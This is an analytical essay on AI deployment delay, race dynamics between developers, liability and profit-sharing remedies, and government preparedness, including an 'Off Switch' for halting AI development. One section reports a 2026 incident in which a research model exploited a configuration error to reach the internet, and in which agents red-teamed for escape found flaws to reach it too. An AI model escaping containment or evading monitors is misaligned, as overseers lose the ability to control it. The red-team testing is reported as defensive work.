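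Bostrom's models of superintelligence also include no way to undo a failed launch, so *s* is zero there too. Yet in many of them the best choice is a short delay or none. Bostrom differs from Growiec and Prettner over what a very long or very rich life is worth, and his estimates of the losses from delay count only people now alive. His shortest delays also come partly from cases where waiting hardly improves safety, which is like a low *q*. Better evidence about whether people can correct a running AI would do little to settle this disagreement unless it showed that *s* was well above zero.

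Gans's argument is most persuasive where *s* is high and *q* is low, as with a customer-service system that a company can withdraw in an afternoon but can't properly assess until customers use it. If *s* is high and *k* is low, the choice between deploying and holding back hardly matters. With *s* at 0.95 and *k* at 2 per cent, deploying is worth 78 and holding back is worth 78.4.

### When nobody knows how reliable correction is

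If people can put probabilities on *s*, they can use its average. Suppose that *s* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. Deploying under correction is then worth 62, the same as if *s* were known to be 0.55. Finding out the true figure first would still help. If *k* is 30 per cent and there is no rival, people who don't know *s* should deploy, which is worth 62. People who knew it would deploy if it was 0.9 and hold back if it was 0.2, which is worth 66 on average. Finding out before choosing is therefore worth 4.

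But experts may have no sound basis for these probabilities, or even for the range. This is deep uncertainty, and people can respond to it in several ways. They might choose the policy with the best worst case. Or they might try to limit their regret, meaning how far they could fall short of the result they would have had by choosing correctly. Suppose they agree only that *s* is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and that no rival will deploy:

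| | Deploy: worst case | Hold back: worst case | Deploy: greatest regret | Hold back: greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10% | 48 | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| *k* = 30% | 48 | 56 | 8 | 20 |

If the delay destroys 10 per cent of the AI's value, both rules favour holding back. If it destroys 30 per cent, the worst-case rule still favours holding back, but the regret rule favours deploying.

The worst-case rule's answer also depends on which uncertainties people include. If they accept that *p* could be as high as 0.6, then with *k* at 30 per cent the worst case for holding back falls to 46.4, and the rule favours deploying. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which quantities to treat as unknown.

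Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list dislike of unknown odds as one of three possible economic grounds for precaution, along with irreversibility and the effect of risk attitudes described earlier. They also warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence. If nobody has shown whether correction is reliable, an AI company could cite that gap to defend its launch, and a competitor could cite it to argue that the launch should be stopped.

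One safeguard is to work out the value of *s* at which the decision would change before arguing about its actual value. With *k* at 10 per cent and no rival, the decision changes at 0.8. Two experts who put *s* at 0.3 and 0.6 would disagree about how well correction works, but they should both hold back. People could use the delay to run the tests suggested earlier, in which engineers try to correct models trained to resist. Fourteen successes in fourteen attempts would give about 95 per cent confidence that *s* was above 0.8 for such models. With one failure, they would need at least 22 attempts.

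## What happens when rivals share the option, and can it be made to last?

In the comparison of policies, people could decide together whether to deploy an AI or hold it back. In practice, several companies and governments have the option to wait, and any one of them can end it for everyone by deploying. Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back this year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The most optimistic developer tends to decide for everyone, a problem that Bostrom and two co-authors named the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

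The option to correct advanced AI is also divided among rival developers. Each can shut down its own systems but not anyone else's, so a company with excellent control of its AI is still exposed to a careless competitor. Humanity has no board or chain of command that could order every dangerous system to stop.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, describes how a race could continue even when the winner expects to lose by it. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and brings a prize *V*, and the other player, the follower, gets a share *S* of it. If the AI is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

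leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player who expects the rival to deploy has to choose between these two positions. Both include the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out of the difference:

gain from being first = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

Suppose that the prize is 100, the investment is 10, the AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

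| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Gain from being first | Deploying first is profitable if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | −40 | 70 | 62.5 |
| 400 | −10 | −80 | 70 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 262.5 |

In the last row, a player expects to lose 130 by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 200 if the rival deploys first. The gain from deploying first is 70 no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

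On these figures, players have a reason to race for any prize above 12.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to the figure in the last column the "suicide region". It extends to 62.5 in the first row and 262.5 in the third. A larger catastrophe widens the region because it raises the prize that would justify deployment but not the prize at which players start to race.

Avoiding this region wouldn't be enough to protect both players, because a leader who deploys only when it expects to gain still ignores what the follower would lose. If each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, the two can expect a combined gain only if the prize exceeds 112.5.

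The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because an unsafe AI brings no prize. If the chance of a safe AI fell to 0.1, the expected prize would be 10, no more than the investment, and neither player would have a reason to race. Tan assumes that both players would suffer equally and leaves unequal losses to later research, but the cancellation doesn't seem to depend on this, because each player's own loss appears in both payoffs it compares, whatever the rival stands to lose.

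Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that can retaliate expects to survive if it doesn't strike first, so the damage from a nuclear war counts only against striking. In his model of the AI race, a player who holds back has no such protection.

### When restraint lowers the risk

In the model, the danger is the same whoever deploys. But suppose that when one player drops out, the rival feels less pressure and spends longer on safety, which raises its chance of a safe AI from 80 per cent to 90 and so halves the chance of a catastrophe. The gain from being first then falls to 70 − 0.1*D*, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If *D* is more than 700, a player does better by coming second.

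Beliefs about the rival can also have the opposite effect. If each player thinks that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has only a 70 per cent chance, the gain from being first rises to 70 + 0.1*D*.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Gain from being first if the risk is the same whoever deploys | If dropping out makes the rival safer | If each player thinks the rival is less safe |
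|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| 400 | 70 | 30 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 70 | −30 | 170 |

Tan calls the extra gain in the last column the "saviour premium". If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, a player who believes it is safer than its rival would deploy an AI that brought it no prize, just to keep the rival from deploying. Both players can believe this, although they can't both be right. Tan finds such reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

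The model also assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. The next table adds the possibility that both hold back, in which case they get no prize and no catastrophe, for a payoff of 0. It assumes that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Both hold back | Deploy alone | Both try to deploy | Rival deploys alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival will is above |
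|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 30 | −5 | −40 | No chance is high enough |
| 400 | 0 | −10 | −45 | −80 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −130 | −165 | −200 | 21% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by deploying, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither deployed. In the other two rows, even winning the race is worse than having no race, so a player who could rely on the rival to hold back would hold back too. But a player who expects the rival to deploy will still try to deploy first.

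To find the figure in the second row, let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth −80(1 − *q*), while trying to deploy is worth −10*q* − 45(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is about 0.78. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the figure is only 0.21. So the size of the catastrophe cancels out only for a player who is sure the rival will deploy. For anyone less certain, a larger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. The zero in the table probably also understates the value of restraint, since players who hold back may be able to deploy a safer system later.

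*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for racing assumes that states put their survival first and think superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that, under these same assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. It concludes that cooperation is both preferable and strategically sound.

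*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more qualified result. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, so restraint means going more slowly. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that accumulating risks that threaten everyone could create the conditions for cooperation.

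Tan answers that Abraham and her co-authors describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas he describes one already under way, in which each player assumes the rival will accelerate. In the table's terms, he sets the chance that the rival will hold back at about zero. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, disputes the popular version of this reasoning, in which a country may as well build dangerous AI because somebody worse will otherwise build it first. Whether that is true depends partly on what rivals can learn about and promise one another, and governments can change both.

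The two views also differ on what a limited AI disaster would do. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would have little effect, because it would only raise players' estimates of a loss that cancels out. It could even speed up the race if each player thought itself the safer one. On the other view, if the disaster persuaded rivals that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 400, the chance of the other's restraint that a player needs before holding back would fall from 78 per cent to 21 per cent. The disaster could therefore help, but only if the rivals already had some trust in each other.

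### Penalties for the winner, compensation for the loser

Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys. Because the follower doesn't face it, the penalty doesn't cancel out when a player compares leading with following. To make the leader act as though it bore both players' losses, the penalty for a catastrophe has to be twice each player's loss from it. If each would lose 400, the penalty is 800, and players will no longer race for any prize below 212.5. Half that penalty would be enough to stop deployments from which the leader itself expects a net loss.

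After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or collect the penalty. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

A penalty can also be smaller if it is certain. In the example, a certain loss of 160 deters a developer as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 800. But 160 is still more than the prize, and Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best for severe disasters that society would survive, and thinks smaller deposits would still help somewhat.

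He also concedes that a leader might consider dominance worth the lost deposit. If winning gave a country power over all its rivals, that country might take the deposit back.

The second remedy makes losing less frightening. Under a "windfall clause", the winner agrees in advance to share the gains from a successful AI. If the prize is 100, promising the follower a quarter of it lowers the gain from being first from 70 to 30. The gain disappears when the follower's share reaches about 44 per cent. A rival might doubt that the winner would hand over so much, since a country strong enough to dominate everyone else could also keep the whole prize.

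Monitoring could help or harm, depending on the stage of the race. A country that knows its rival is years behind can take its time over safety, but one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing. He doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they don't change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, though, a verified agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it gives each side good enough grounds to expect restraint from the other.

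### OpenAI's September pause

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet.

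OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed both internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI evidently had the means and the will to stop, and it used the time to learn things it might not have discovered otherwise, which fits the option theory of the 1970s. But it lost only 11 days, and it decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The repairs also concerned whether the models could get out, which is separate from whether their aims are good. The company said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

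The pause is compatible with Tan's model. When a company's agents break into other organisations' systems, that company may face lawsuits and lose customers while its competitors don't. These costs are private, so they don't cancel. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which suggests the costs could be considerable. A company that pauses because of them might not pause for a danger it shares equally with its rivals.

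Competitors would also have found it hard to match OpenAI's timing. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know promptly whether the others are still holding back.

Tan points to earlier events as evidence that competition makes companies less cautious. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI safe, after the team's two leaders resigned. Neither that decision nor the September pause settles how companies would behave under greater pressure. A better test would be whether a leading company accepts a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

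### Preparing governments to act later

If companies can't be relied on to stop, governments could prepare to intervene. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend very heavily on becoming able to regulate it well. They rely on four assumptions:

1. AI could bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
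2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

The fourth assumption makes this an argument for acting now. If the capacity takes four years to build and transformative AI has a constant hazard of arrival of 10 per cent a year, the chance that the government is ready first is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Starting two years later lowers that chance to 55 per cent.

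Many of the measures are meant to provide information. Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers even if their company had broken no rule. Winter and Bullock think this would be a small burden on companies. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and since abandoned, would have required about five companies to email a federal office once every few months.

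Other measures would help officials use what they learn. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, including a "reserve corps" from the private sector to call on in an emergency. They would test advanced models themselves and set up secure ways to share the results between agencies and with allies. They would also help companies protect model weights from theft, since a government can't control how people use a system once a foreign power has taken a copy.

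The law would have to stay flexible too. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, lawmakers would have had to pass another to change the limit, which an agency could have updated much faster.

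For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might not have repealed or replaced the ban.

These measures preserve the government's ability to make a good decision later. They make it easier to detect problems and respond to them, but they don't slow AI development or reduce what a company gains by deploying first. If a system that people can't correct arrives before the danger is clear, the measures will be of little use.

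Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accept a similar limit in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid strategic disaster and keep its leaders' long-term options open however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

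Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and political effort. Even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, they say, the other 5 per cent would justify the money and effort many times over. But this reasoning supports almost any measure with a small chance of helping. It doesn't help a government decide which of two measures should get its few available experts, or identify measures that might do harm.

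### An off switch for the industry

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to have a more drastic option, which they call an "Off Switch". This is the infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to using it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and they expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction by default.

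The infrastructure has three parts:

- **Technical.** Inspectors need to find the large computing centres that dangerous AI depends on and check what their owners are doing with them.
- **Legal.** Governments need the power to close projects at home, and a treaty that specifies what is forbidden, how states will verify compliance, and what happens to violators.
- **Institutional.** Somebody has to have the authority to order a halt, with a clear chain of command, safeguards against seizure of the switch, and an emergency plan.

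Much of this remains unanswered. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow. They acknowledge that plans for an Off Switch have lacked a concrete design, and suggest that a US-only version might be a first step.

A halt could begin as an emergency response and last months or years, giving governments time to negotiate a long moratorium. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, says many uses of AI would probably remain legal even under a moratorium, such as narrow systems for medical problems. It also says humanity may get no warning shot before a disaster, so governments might have to act without one.

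Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a comparable "pause button" and compare the institutions behind it to a tax system, in which legislators set the rules, employers withhold tax in advance, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. People will ignore the rules if nobody enforces them and cheat if nobody audits. They too would let regulators revise the threshold quickly, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

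The ability to build an Off Switch may not last. Advanced AI currently requires many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so its development can be monitored. If developers come to need fewer chips, or more countries start making their own, inspectors will miss more projects. Barnett and Scher also ask at what point capable models would be so widespread that no authority could stop their use.

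| | Radical Optionality | Off Switch |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps open | A government's ability to regulate well later | The world's ability to stop dangerous AI development and use |
| Cost before anyone uses it | Public money and scarce experts | The same, plus worldwide monitoring and hard diplomacy |
| Cost if governments use it | Depends on the rules they choose | The benefits of advanced AI, possibly for decades |
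| What it presupposes | Officials will recognise the danger while they can still act | Major powers will cooperate, and inspectors can find dangerous projects |
| Effect on a race | Little direct effect | Could give each side grounds to expect restraint |

The last row shows the main advantage of the Off Switch. In Tan's model, a player who holds back can expect the rival to deploy. If inspectors could confirm that the rival had stopped too, holding back would become the better choice in the two rows of the earlier table where the catastrophe is large. In the first row of that table, where deploying alone is profitable, states would also have to punish violations.

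Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low if governments build an Off Switch and then use it to halt AI development. They rate the risk of losing control as high both in a race led by the US government and under today's light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low ones depend on the halt, because building the switch without using it would leave the risks of the race much as they were.

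### Too weak, too powerful or never used

AI companies have little reason to oppose Radical Optionality. Winter and Bullock think the burden on them is light. As evidence, they mention that none of the companies affected by the Biden administration's reporting rule objected to its basic idea, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported more government testing. The lack of opposition could equally mean that the measures won't prevent anything the companies want to do.

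A more serious worry is that preparation could become an excuse for delay, much as firms keep giving doubtful projects another year. Winter and Bullock don't say what evidence would be enough to end the preparatory stage. But they recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs, and writing these rules early would partly address the worry.

They also argue that people who want stricter laws should support these measures in the meantime, because a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of passing soon. That is good advice if the two campaigns don't compete for the same political effort. Leaving the matter to the industry would be weaker still. A group of companies might write better safety standards than a government could, but it couldn't force a competitor to follow them.

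Governments could misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, using or threatening to use them to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. These powers included excluding a company from defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model, both of which a government might need to do in a real emergency.

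For this reason, they left wider emergency powers out of their proposal. They would also give elected politicians oversight of the regulators and require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. These precautions make abuse less likely, but they could also leave officials without the authority to stop a danger they see clearly.

Barnett and Scher would create that authority. They accept that someone could abuse it, and rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as moderate even under their preferred plan. Their main safeguard is a treaty that binds all members equally and that the members enforce together. Barnett and Scher think this is much safer than letting one country win the race and then impose a halt on everyone else.

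Sharing authority over the switch makes it harder to abuse but can also make it harder to use. Suppose five powers control it. When the danger is real, each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it and voting to halt. In a year without real danger, each has a 5 per cent chance of voting to halt by mistake. If they judge independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting when the danger is real | Chance of a false alarm in a year without danger |
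|---|---|---|
| One of five | More than 99.9% | 23% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | Almost none |

Barnett and Scher name the UN Security Council as one body that might hold the authority. Each of its five permanent members has a veto, so the council would work much like the case in the last row. Real governments also would not judge independently. The country with the most advanced AI would have the most to lose from a halt, and it might also have the system that most needed stopping.

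A treaty could reduce this problem by making a pause the default. If a warning sign that the members had agreed on in advance appeared, such as an AI escaping from its developer and resisting recapture, a short pause would start automatically, and three of the five powers would have to vote to end it. No single country could then block the response to a real danger, and a majority could end the pause within days if the alarm was false.
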